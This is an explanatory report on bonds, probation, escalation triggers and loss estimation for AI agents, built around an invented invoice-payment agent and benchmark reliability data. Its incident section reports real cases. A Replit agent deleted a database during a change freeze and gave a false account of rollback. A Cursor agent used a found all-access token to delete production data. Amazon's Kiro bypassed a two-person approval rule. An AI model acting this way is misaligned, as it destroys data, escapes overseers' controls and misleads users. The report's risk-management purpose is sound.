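# Performance bonds and escalation triggers for deploying AI agents

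## What bonds, probation and triggers are for

A performance bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that a contractor puts up before work starts and loses if the work fails in a way the contract defines. Builders post them routinely, and an organisation that wants to give a task to an AI agent can ask for one too. This organisation is the deployer, and it bears the first loss if the task goes wrong. The provider is the company that builds or runs the agent and sells its work. The deployer can also put the agent on probation, which means limiting what the agent may do while its reliability is unknown. And it can set triggers, which are measurements with thresholds, fixed in advance, that oblige someone to act when performance falls.

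### Agents and their test scores

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out (by sending an email or changing a database record, say), and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans the next step. The software can also pause at chosen points until a person approves. When an agent has fewer of these checkpoints, more of its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them.

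In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay 100 supplier invoices each working day, averaging $1,500 each. When the agent makes a bad payment, such as a duplicate or the wrong amount, staff find out five working days later. The company never recovers 40% of the money, and each bad payment costs another $200 to clean up. Suppose the provider advertises a 95% success rate on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method). Even taken at face value, that rate would mean five failed invoices a day, and there are good reasons to doubt the rate.

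One is that an average doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran each task on two benchmarks five times, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always handles 80% of tasks and never handles the rest has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds four times in five on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.36. A deployer can learn which tasks the first agent fails and stop assigning them to it, but the second agent might fail on any task. The paper found low consistency in every model, and only small gains in overall reliability across two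 years of releases. On the customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. That is discouraging for anyone planning to automate payments, though the analysis covered just 26 tasks and relied on a language model as judge.

Test conditions also tend to be tidier than those in an accounts department. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 24 invented tasks, including one that involved matching invoices to purchase orders. Each model did every task once with the right information from the start and once with an outdated item that was later corrected. In 52 of the 360 pairs, the model succeeded when it had the right information from the start but failed when it had to use the correction. The reverse happened in 20 pairs. Each version ran only once, so some of these differences are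 due to chance, but chance alone would not produce such a large imbalance.

In the twelve tasks that required changing a record, the researchers also made the system return an unclear status after the first attempt. When the change had not gone through, the agents completed 14 of 180 runs, compared with 70 of 180 when replies were normal. An agent that pays invoices will face the same situation whenever a bank's system times out. Several of these models were weak even under normal conditions, where three completed no tasks, so the drop is more informative than the 14 completions alone.

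Better models do not solve the problem, because the errors that remain are hard to test for. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, misreading or poor professional judgment accounted for 85% of the erroneous attempts by the strongest group. Some agents, for example, paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month. Such mistakes depend on what an instruction means in a particular business, and a general benchmark covers little of that. Test results also depend on the set-up. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents' success rates moved by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

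### How a bond works on a building site

The owner of a building project asks for the bond, and the contractor obtains it from a surety, a financial company that guarantees the contractor's performance for a fee. If the contractor defaults, the surety can help the contractor finish, bring in another builder, or pay the owner's extra cost of finishing the job. The textbook chapter *Surety Bonds* gives a hypothetical case. A contractor defaults on a $5 million contract after receiving $1.5 million, so $3.5 million remains unpaid. Finishing the building costs the owner $4.75 million, and the contract sets $300,000 in damages for delay. The surety owes $4.75 million minus $3.5 million plus $300,000, or $1.55 million.

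The bond pays only up to a ceiling, usually the contract price. For US government construction contracts above $150,000, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.102-2 Amount required* (2026) sets the ceiling at 100% of the price unless the contracting officer decides that a smaller amount is enough. To be paid, the owner has to establish that the contractor is in default. The surety may lose its right to reimbursement if it pays a claim it could have fought, so it often sides with the contractor.

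That right to reimbursement separates a surety from an insurer. The contractor promises to repay whatever the surety pays out, and the surety often demands the same promise from the contractor's owners or parent company. An insurer expects losses and covers them with premiums from many customers, whereas a surety expects to get its money back and so refuses contractors whose ability it doubts.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares construction with industries that have settled on other protections. The table draws on its comparison and definitions.

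| Protection | Typical setting | Source of the money | When it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | Construction, government contracts | The surety, which then reclaims it from the contractor | The contractor defaults |
| Escrow | Online marketplaces | The buyer's own payment, in a third party's hands | On delivery to the seller; otherwise back to the buyer |
| Collateral | Cryptocurrency lending | The borrower's own locked assets | The borrower defaults |
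| Liability insurance | Medicine, law, accounting | The insurer | A covered loss occurs |

Hua and colleagues list the surety as the party that bears the remaining risk in construction. But the contractor must repay the surety for the claims it pays, so the surety bears that risk mainly when the contractor has run out of money.

For an AI agent, the categories overlap. A provider can buy a guarantee from a surety or lock up its own cash as collateral, and either is a performance bond if it is forfeited after a defined failure. Blockchain systems call the locked assets a "stake" and the forfeiture "slashing". An escrow agent might hold the cash, and an underwriter, which prices a risk and agrees to pay for losses in return for a premium, might cover losses that exceed the cash. Hua and colleagues' proposed Agentic Risk Standard combines escrow, collateral and underwriting.

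Escrow of the provider's fee is the weakest of these for the invoice agent. If the invented provider charges $1 an invoice, a failed job returns $1 to a deployer who has just sent $1,500 to the wrong account. A bond set at the contract price, as in construction, would also cover too little, though by a smaller margin, because the agent handles far more money than the provider earns from it. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.103-2 Performance bonds*, which covers work other than construction, addresses this kind of exposure. The first situation it lists that may warrant a bond is a contract that puts government property or funds in the contractor's hands.

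### Compensation and deterrence

A bond can compensate the victim of a failure and give the provider a reason to prevent one. The Hamilton Project's *Modernizing Bonding Requirements for Natural Gas Producers* (2012) argues for bonds in gas drilling on both grounds. The driller gets its money back if it leaves the site in good order, and otherwise the regulator spends the money on the clean-up. Ordinary legal liability is meant to serve the same two purposes, but Boyd's *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001) explains that it often fails because a bankrupt polluter pays its victims nothing, and the prospect of escaping through bankruptcy weakens the incentive to take care. A young company whose agent moves $150,000 a day of someone else's money could easily be in the same position.

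The two purposes can require quite different sums. The sum needed for compensation depends on the size of the loss, while the sum needed for deterrence depends on how much the provider saves by being careless and how much carelessness raises its chance of losing the bond. Suppose, in another invented case, that skipping a round of tests saves the provider $2,000 and raises its chance of forfeiting the bond by five percentage points. The provider then profits from skipping the tests if the bond is below $40,000, since 5% of $40,000 is $2,000. Yet the failure might cost the deployer only $10,000. Where precautions are cheap and failures are always discovered, a small bond may keep the provider careful even though it covers only a fraction of the damage.

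This arithmetic ignores reputation, which matters a lot in construction. A contractor whose surety takes a loss will struggle to get another bond, and without bonds it cannot bid for much of the available work. Agent providers face no equivalent so far. If an underwriter covers the whole loss and never asks the provider for repayment, the deployer is compensated but the provider has lost little. The agent itself has nothing to forfeit, so a bond works only by motivating the people who build and run the agent, and only as far as they can reduce the failure rate.

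### Probation and triggers

Probation starts with a limited set of actions, amounts and cases, called the probationary scope. The invented invoice agent might begin with 20 invoices a day, none above $500, all from suppliers the company has paid before, while staff handle the rest. Promotion widens what the agent may do without approval, and demotion narrows it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot into production, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. They also want these minimums to rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

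A trigger pairs a measurement with a threshold and a consequence. For instance, two bad payments among any 200 might oblige the company to have staff approve every payment until someone finds the cause. This is escalation, which passes decisions from the agent to a person or a higher authority. The consequence could also be demotion, or withdrawal, which takes the agent off the task. Triggers are necessary because an agent with a good record can become less reliable when, for example, suppliers change their invoice formats or the company replaces its database. Rabanser and colleagues call for repeated testing over time because reliability may degrade without anyone noticing. The company should set the threshold beforehand because a manager whose budget now depends on the agent will find it easy to explain away a bad week.

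It is safer to build triggers on outcomes that someone else has checked than to rely on the agent to flag its own doubtful cases. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), no agent's stated confidence seemed to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones better than random guessing. Rabanser and colleagues saw recent models improve at this on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks.

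Scope, bond and triggers depend on one another, as the invented company's figures show. At full scope, the agent makes 500 payments in the five days before the company discovers the first bad one. An average bad payment costs $800 ($600 of lost money and $200 of clean-up), so if all 500 went wrong, the loss would be $400,000. On probation, the agent makes at most 100 payments of up to $500 in the same period, and the worst case is 100 times $400, or $40,000. Both totals are based on the extreme assumption that every payment goes wrong. A $40,000 bond covers everything the agent could lose on probation. If the company then promotes the agent to the full job without raising the bond, up to $360,000 of possible loss is uncovered. A trigger that demotes the agent brings the possible loss back within the bond.

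Bonds in older industries have not always kept pace with the obligations they cover. When the price of an American government building contract goes up, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires additional bonding equal to the increase. By contrast, the Hamilton Project reported that the minimum bond for gas drilling on federal land had stood at $10,000 since 1960 and had lost more than 80% of its value to inflation. It also reported that many regulators let a single "blanket" bond cover all of a company's wells. One producer went bankrupt in 2001 with a $125,000 bond and 120 wells to plug, and by 2012 the public had paid more than $2 million towards the clean-up.

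No agreed standard exists for bonds, probation or triggers for AI agents. In most current deployments, as Hua and colleagues describe them, the user pays the fee up front and bears any loss if something goes wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, writes that nobody has to pay the user back. That probably overstates things, since a contract or the general law may still give the user a claim. Chandler Fang, who co-wrote the proposal, told Lichtenberg that the paper was a first step. Its supporting evidence is a simulation of 5,000 made-up jobs that does not try to match real failure rates. The other evidence on agents also comes from proposals, simulations and a few small pilots. Construction and drilling offer evidence from real defaults and unpaid bills, but an agent can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices,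 which a builder does not usually do.

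## Estimating the damage a task could do

The cost of a repeated mistake depends less on the model than on where the agent works. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial workflow. In their simulated portfolio, an insurer that charged every customer the same price for the same agent overcharged low-exposure customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. No single damage figure fits all of a provider's customers, so each deployer has to work out its own.

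### From a task description to a list of exposures

A task description such as "pay supplier invoices" leaves out most of what the agent could damage. The deployer needs to list the systems the agent can reach, what it can do in each, whether staff can undo its actions, how fast it acts and how long a fault would go unnoticed. The table lists these details for the hypothetical invoice agent, assuming the company also lets it edit supplier records and send email.

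| System | What the agent can do | Can staff undo it? | Pace | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Send payments | They recover 60% of the money | 100 a day | Five working days |
| Supplier records | Change bank details | Yes, but not the payments already sent | Hundreds in minutes | When a supplier complains |
| Email | Send documents to outsiders | No | Seconds | Possibly never |

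The list should include access that the task doesn't require. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares unused permissions to undrawn credit lines, which banks count as partial exposure because borrowers tend to draw on them in a crisis. An agent may use permissions it never used in testing if it hits an obstacle or if an attacker manipulates it with a doctored document. Removing a permission is often the easiest way to reduce the estimate. In the rest of the example, the invented company has removed the agent's access to supplier records and email, leaving only payments.

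The column on undoing deserves the most care. Xu and colleagues score each action an agent takes by multiplying its other risk factors by its irreversibility, so reading a file scores zero however many systems the agent can reach. Removing irreversibility changed their ranking of risks more than removing any other factor. The score predicts failure only modestly, though. In 5,000 software-engineering runs, a failed run scored as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

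### Tasks that risk the fee and tasks that risk more

Hua and colleagues sort tasks by whether the user has to hand over money or authority before anyone can check the result. Making slides or writing a report is a fee-only task, because the user can inspect the product and refuse to pay for it. Trading is a fund-involving task, because the agent needs the user's money to do the work and may lose it before there is anything to inspect. Refunding the fee compensates the user for a bad report but, as with the invoice provider's $1 charge, covers almost none of the money lost in a trade.

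The same reasoning applies to a database or a set of passwords. Hua and colleagues observe that an agent with access to such assets may corrupt or disclose them, and that the total loss is hard to bound in advance.

The same task can belong to either of their two categories, depending on whether someone checks the result before it has any effect. They class tax filing as fee-only, yet they also warn that a filing error can bring penalties and audits. The taxpayer risks only the fee if someone competent checks the return before the agent submits it. Similarly, a market report stops being fee-only if a manager acts on it without checking it. It is safer to treat a task as fee-only only if such a check takes place. The invoice agent's task does not qualify, because the money leaves as soon as the agent acts.

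### Maximum credible loss

The maximum credible loss is the largest loss a task could plausibly cause before someone notices and stops it. When an agent repeats a small action many times, the deployer can estimate it with a simple planning formula:

**maximum credible loss = actions per day × detection lag × (average value × unrecovered share + clean-up cost)**

Detection lag is the time between a failure and its discovery. The part in brackets is the cost of one bad action, and the rest is the number of actions the agent completes before anyone knows. For the invented invoice agent, where an isolated error costs $800, the formula gives the full-scope total from earlier:

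100 × 5 × ($1,500 × 0.4 + $200) = 500 × $800 = $400,000

An isolated error costs $800. The larger figure assumes that every payment in five working days goes wrong. This is unlikely, but it could happen if an update made the agent read the account number from the wrong line of the invoice. Every payment would then go wrong until a supplier complained.

Halving each input in turn shows which ones matter most.

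| Input | Halved to | Maximum credible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 50 | $200,000 |
| Detection lag | 2.5 days | $200,000 |
| Average value | $750 | $250,000 |
| Unrecovered share | 20% | $250,000 |
| Clean-up cost | $100 | $350,000 |

Pace and detection lag affect the total equally, but reducing them costs the company different amounts. If the agent pays only 50 invoices a day, staff have to pay the other 50, whereas a quicker check doesn't reduce the agent's workload. If the company compared each day's bank statement with its purchase orders and found faults within one working day, the maximum credible loss would fall to $80,000.

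Detection lag is also the input a deployer is most likely to underestimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, notes that a failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. (The paper's lead author works for an AI insurer.) In a payment log, for example, a transfer to the wrong account looks much like a correct one. The deployer should count the days until somebody outside the system would object, and add the time it takes to switch the agent off.

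The figure for actions per day needs similar care, because 100 is the agent's normal workload and a faulty agent may exceed it. If the agent got stuck in a loop and the software let it make 1,000 payments a day, the estimate would be $4 million, or the bank balance if that was less. The $400,000 estimate holds only if something other than the agent enforces the limit of 100.

### Two deleted databases

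The formula suits many small actions, but sometimes a single command does all the damage. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025), drawing largely on Lemkin's own posts, reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to the agent's reply, a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive offered him a refund (SFist, 2025), which would have done little to make up for a permanent loss of the data.

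The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature. A deployer that wants to know what it can undo should read the documentation and then restore a test copy, rather than rely on the agent's answer.

In the second case, a coding agent from the company Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that supplies software to car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the version of events from Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to delete the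 database. Deletions made through Railway's website could be reversed for 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, which had no such grace period.

The deletion took about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the founder, Jeremy Crane, at first believed he had lost three months of reservations and customer sign-ups, and that the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups, and its staff restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, who confirmed the recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

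Neither company seems to have lost its data for good, but neither knew that at the time. For this kind of failure, a deployer should estimate the loss both with a working backup and without one. If the backup works, the loss is the hours offline multiplied by the cost per hour, plus the cost of the clean-up. If it doesn't, the deployer has to add the cost of rebuilding the data or doing without it.

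The second estimate applies when the deployer notices the fault too late. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers on its Core plan can restore a production database from the past seven days of history. Five working days usually span seven calendar days, so a company that took as long as the invented one to notice a fault would find it just as that window closed, and too late for a 48-hour window.

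Published accounts of incidents are an uneven guide to the size of losses. Four months after the PocketOS deletion, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) still described the backups as lost and didn't mention the recovery. Incident databases also miss many incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) assembled 695 incidents from two public collections. It compared the entries with "agent" in the title, 20 in one collection and 16 in the other, and found only six incidents in both. Both collections rely on public reports, so they probably include few of the inexpensive failures that drew little attention. A deployer can use them to learn what might go wrong, but not to estimate a typical loss.

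### Why the average says little about the worst case

Expected loss is the average loss over many periods. Suppose the invented agent gets one invoice in 200 wrong through unrelated slips. Over five working days, that makes 2.5 bad payments on average, costing $2,000 in total. The maximum credible loss for the same five days is 200 times as much, because a misread field or a stolen password affects every invoice. You couldn't predict this loss from a long record of small slips, because they have different causes.

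The factors that raise expected harm also tend to worsen together. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, break expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how much the action can reach. Severity depends in turn on recoverability, which is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. They simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, with attackers active in 3% of them. An attack simultaneously made harmful actions more likely, cut recoverability from 85% to 25% and widened the blast radius.

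Multiplying the averages of the three factors gave an expected loss of $838 a session. The true average was $1,775, and the loss exceeded $373,000 in one session out of 1,000. Nearly all the worst 1% of sessions were attacks. A deployer that prepared for 99% of sessions would have set aside about $17,000, but the average loss in the remaining 1% was about $166,000. Nagaraj and Lee chose their inputs for illustration, so these amounts aren't forecasts for any real agent. But an attacker who can trigger harmful actions will usually want to hide them too, so the factors will probably worsen together.

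The invoice estimate has the same weakness. Its unrecovered share of 40% comes from ordinary errors, such as duplicate payments, which honest suppliers return. Thieves who submit forged invoices will empty the receiving account. If the unrecovered share doubled to 80%, the maximum credible loss would rise from $400,000 to $700,000.

Average and worst losses may be moving in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues compared an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems with an index of usage, and estimated that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. They think the largest losses are growing, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026. They warn that the data behind the indices are too noisy for strong conclusions, and a few lawsuits are weak evidence of a trend. Still, incidents can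 easily become rarer and the worst ones larger as deployers give more valuable work to more reliable agents.

### Copies of one model fail together

Two agents running on the same model have the same weaknesses, whereas two clerks at different companies who misread an invoice usually make unrelated mistakes. One update to the model can also change both agents overnight. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments.

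Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers like the invoice company, each with a 1% chance per year of a fault costing $400,000. If the faults are independent, about 100 customers have one in a typical year, and the losses total around $40 million. If the faults all come from a single bad update, most years have no losses, but each year carries a 1% chance that all 10,000 customers are hit at once, for a total of $4 billion. The long-run average is the same in both cases.

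Xu and colleagues give a formula for this. If a shared failure occurs with probability q, then as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)². In the invented case, that makes the standard deviation about $39,800 per customer, however many customers join. If failures were independent, it would be about $400 with 10,000 customers.

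Real agents would fall between these extremes, since even copies of one model see different documents. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an agent on its own needed a buffer of $2,245. Each agent in a group of 256 needed $153 if the agents were independent and $782 if they shared a model. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error.

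Some arrangements reduce the problem. Trout and colleagues note that a provider's models tend to fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a standby from another provider. A standby helps in an outage, which everyone can see. It won't help much if the main model is sending payments to the wrong accounts and nobody has noticed.

Shared weaknesses matter inside a single company too. The invoice company might have a second agent check the payments to shorten its detection lag. If both agents run on the same model, the second may misread the same invoice line, and the lag remains five days. The company also needs to add up its exposure across departments, because agents in purchasing and payroll could fail on the same morning.

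### Harm without a price and harm to outsiders

An agent can do harm that doesn't show up in anyone's accounts, such as leaking a supplier's bank details, giving a patient dangerous advice or publishing a false accusation. Hua and colleagues model only monetary losses and say that extending the model to other assets is straightforward, though highly dependent on context. Nagaraj and Lee give good reasons to doubt that it is straightforward. They argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a breach of the rules, and that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They instead score money, data exposure and compliance separately and set a limit for each.

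Courts put prices on such harms, and these can serve as proxies. For defamation, the proxy might be lost business. Trout and colleagues cite Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google after false claims in Google's AI search results cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They expect settlements for deaths could reach millions or tens of millions of dollars each. For privacy, a deployer can at least count the records an agent could expose and estimate the fines.

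All of these proxies measure what a defendant might have to pay, which isn't the same as the harm. Trout and colleagues base their expectation about settlements partly on the defendants' wealth and the youth of the people who died. They also note that insurers have no interest in diffuse harms to society, because nobody can sue over them. An estimate built on legal costs counts these harms as zero. A deployer can still use it to estimate its own liability, provided it doesn't present the number as the total damage.

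People who never chose to use the agent may bear some of the loss. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent. The PocketOS deletion also disrupted car-rental firms that depended on PocketOS's software. At the invoice company, 500 misdirected payments would leave suppliers waiting for their money, and the formula omits that loss. The company should estimate it on a separate line and move any part that suppliers could claim back from the company into the maximum credible loss.

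Nagaraj and Lee argue that no financial buffer works against irreversible harm, and they count a payment that nobody can claw back as irreversible. This goes too far for payments, because $600 from a bond completely replaces a lost $600. The argument is much stronger for a death or a leak of medical records, where money may help the victims but cannot restore what they lost.

For harm of that kind, the expected number of cases is more informative than a dollar total. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, human review still let through an irreversible transfer, typically of about $80,000, in roughly 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 transfers. A company could conceivably budget for those losses, but no bond would make 660 deaths from bad medical advice acceptable.

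They conclude that the system must make such an action impossible. Their formal proof is less general than it sounds, because it assumes that review can't stop irreversible actions, and review stopped many of them in the simulation. But the arithmetic of volume doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is a reason to remove the permission wherever the task can be done without it. The invented company has removed its agent's access to email, so it doesn't have to put a price on the agent emailing suppliers' bank details to a stranger.

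## Estimating the failure rate of an agent without a track record

The expected loss from an agent depends on how often it fails and how much each failure costs. Nobody knows the failure rate of a new agent, and there is no standard way to estimate it. For example, Hua and colleagues leave the estimate to outside risk models that plug into their settlement standard. A deployer can learn something about the failure rate from a short run of clean attempts, but usually less than it seems.

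### The rule of three

Let the failure rate p be the share of attempts that end in a failure of a defined kind, which for the invoice agent is a bad payment. If every attempt fails with probability p regardless of the others, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

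Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

**upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n**

By the rule of three, an agent that completes n tasks without a failure probably has a failure rate below 3/n. If the hypothetical invoice agent makes 300 payments without an error, the company can say that its failure rate is probably below 1%. That bound is weak, because at 100 invoices a day, a 1% rate means one bad payment a day, which costs $800, or $200,000 over a year of 250 working days. If the agent has never done the task, n is zero and the rule gives no bound.

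To support "below 0.1%", the company needs about 3,000 clean payments. A single error raises the number considerably, because the company then has to find the rate at which *zero or one* error would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is n × p ≈ 4.74, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 4,740 payments, or about 6,300 with two errors.

The company has to count every attempt. If it starts again from zero after each error, even an agent that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 300 clean payments in a row. It also has to wait five working days for bad payments to surface, so it can't call the first three days' payments clean until day eight.

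### Starting from a prior

The 95% figure describes how often the method would mislead. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1%. To get a probability of that kind, the deployer has to say what it believed beforehand, and the convenient way to do so is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). After n attempts with x failures, the updated belief is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and the average failure rate it implies is:

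(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The numbers a and b therefore act like failures and successes that the deployer counted before the trial. The table gives the failure rate that the deployer would be 95% sure the agent stays below, for three starting beliefs and different numbers of clean invoices.

| Starting belief | No invoices | 20 clean | 300 clean | 3,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every rate equally likely | 95% | 13% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
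| Beta(1, 19): about 5%, held loosely | 15% | 7.4% | 0.93% | 0.10% |
| Beta(1, 999): about 0.1%, held firmly | 0.30% | 0.29% | 0.23% | 0.07% |

The first row gives nearly the same result as the rule of three. The second might suit a deployer who takes the provider's advertised 95% success rate as a rough guide. In the third, the deployer was sure that the failure rate was below 0.3% before the agent had paid any invoices, so 20 clean invoices barely changed the estimate.

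An early error would barely change the third deployer's estimate either. If one of the first 20 payments had been wrong, the estimate would have risen only from 0.1% to 0.2%, although an agent with a true rate of 0.1% makes an error in its first 20 payments just 2% of the time. The Beta(1, 999) prior has as much weight as data from a thousand invoices, but nobody processed those invoices. When a provider and an underwriter disagree about a new agent, they mostly disagree about the prior, so each should write down its prior and explain the basis for its weight.

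### Repeated runs and clustered failures

This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, that they resemble the agent's future work, and that someone notices each failure. All three assumptions are questionable for agents.

Researchers can check how failures cluster by giving an agent the same task several times. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that Sierra, a company that builds such agents, launched in 2024. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it makes an agent look far better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass^k for a task with c successes in n attempts:

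pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Researchers average this share over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts scores 75% for k = 1, 54% for k = 2, 21% for k = 4 and zero for k = 8. The tester has to reset the system between attempts, because otherwise a second attempt at paying an invoice would be a duplicate payment.

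Many evaluations run each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, criticizes papers for often reporting only an average, and too often from a single run. Several 2026 benchmarks of office work do better. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had agents complete 45 audit workpapers from the files of synthetic companies. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used 507 tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and checked the final state of the database. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) set 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* added to the τ-bench family a banking domain in which an agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents.

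The last column of the table, calculated from the average, shows how often all k attempts would succeed if every task were equally hard for the agent.

| Benchmark | Model | k | Average success | All k succeed | All k, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69.2% | 44.4% | 5.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
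| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Rupawalla, single-turn tasks | GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 55.0% | 32.0% | 0.8% |
| Rupawalla, single-turn tasks | Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 38.5% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Sierra | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

Average success overstates how dependable these agents are. But in most rows, the agent repeats its successes far more often than predicted in the last column, solving some tasks nearly every time and repeatedly failing others. The exception is Gemini 4 Argon, which solved 19 of the 25 tasks at least once but none of them eight times.

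The designers made these tasks hard, so the averages are a poor guide to performance on routine invoices. The clustering of failures on particular tasks is more relevant. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agents had to refund a merchant and collect a processing fee. In 27 of 32 attempts, spread across four companies' models, they deducted the fee from the refund and then charged it again. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of three attempts at every task.

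Suppose the company's 300 clean invoices came from 30 suppliers, ten from each. If the agent's success depends entirely on a supplier's layout, the company has 30 observations instead of 300, and the bound is about 10%. For partial dependence, survey statisticians use this formula:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 300 invoices count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5.5%. A record with no failures contains no information about ρ, so the company has to assume a value. Testing more suppliers would help more than testing more invoices from the same ones.

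pass^k measures how reliably an agent repeats one task, such as paying the same landlord's invoice every month, so it doesn't give the chance of getting through a day of 100 different invoices without an error. Even an agent that pays 99% of invoices correctly has only a 37% chance of an error-free day, if its errors are independent.

### Unrepresentative attempts

Classical reliability engineering defines a failure rate for a known mix of demands under stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't transfer to AI agents, because an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, and "failure" is itself ambiguous. Their argument is persuasive for a general assistant but less so for the invoice agent, because the company can define a bad payment and last year's invoices are a fair guide to next year's. The company could run the agent on 3,000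 of last year's invoices, with payments switched off, and compare the results with what staff paid.

Such a replay would miss anything that has changed since. Rabanser and colleagues measured sensitivity to small changes by rewording each task five ways without altering its meaning. Most of the strongest models coped on customer-service tasks, but several did markedly worse on open-ended research tasks. Timeouts and error messages did little harm to most models. By contrast, an unclear status caused most runs to fail in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because an explicit error is easier to recover from than an ambiguous reply.

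Fraud is a worse problem, because the attacker chooses the cases. The agent may have paid many honest invoices without ever having handled a forged one. An attacker can also keep trying, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each forgery has a 2% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 64%. The company needs to test the agent separately on forged invoices, although this test only covers the tricks that its testers think of.

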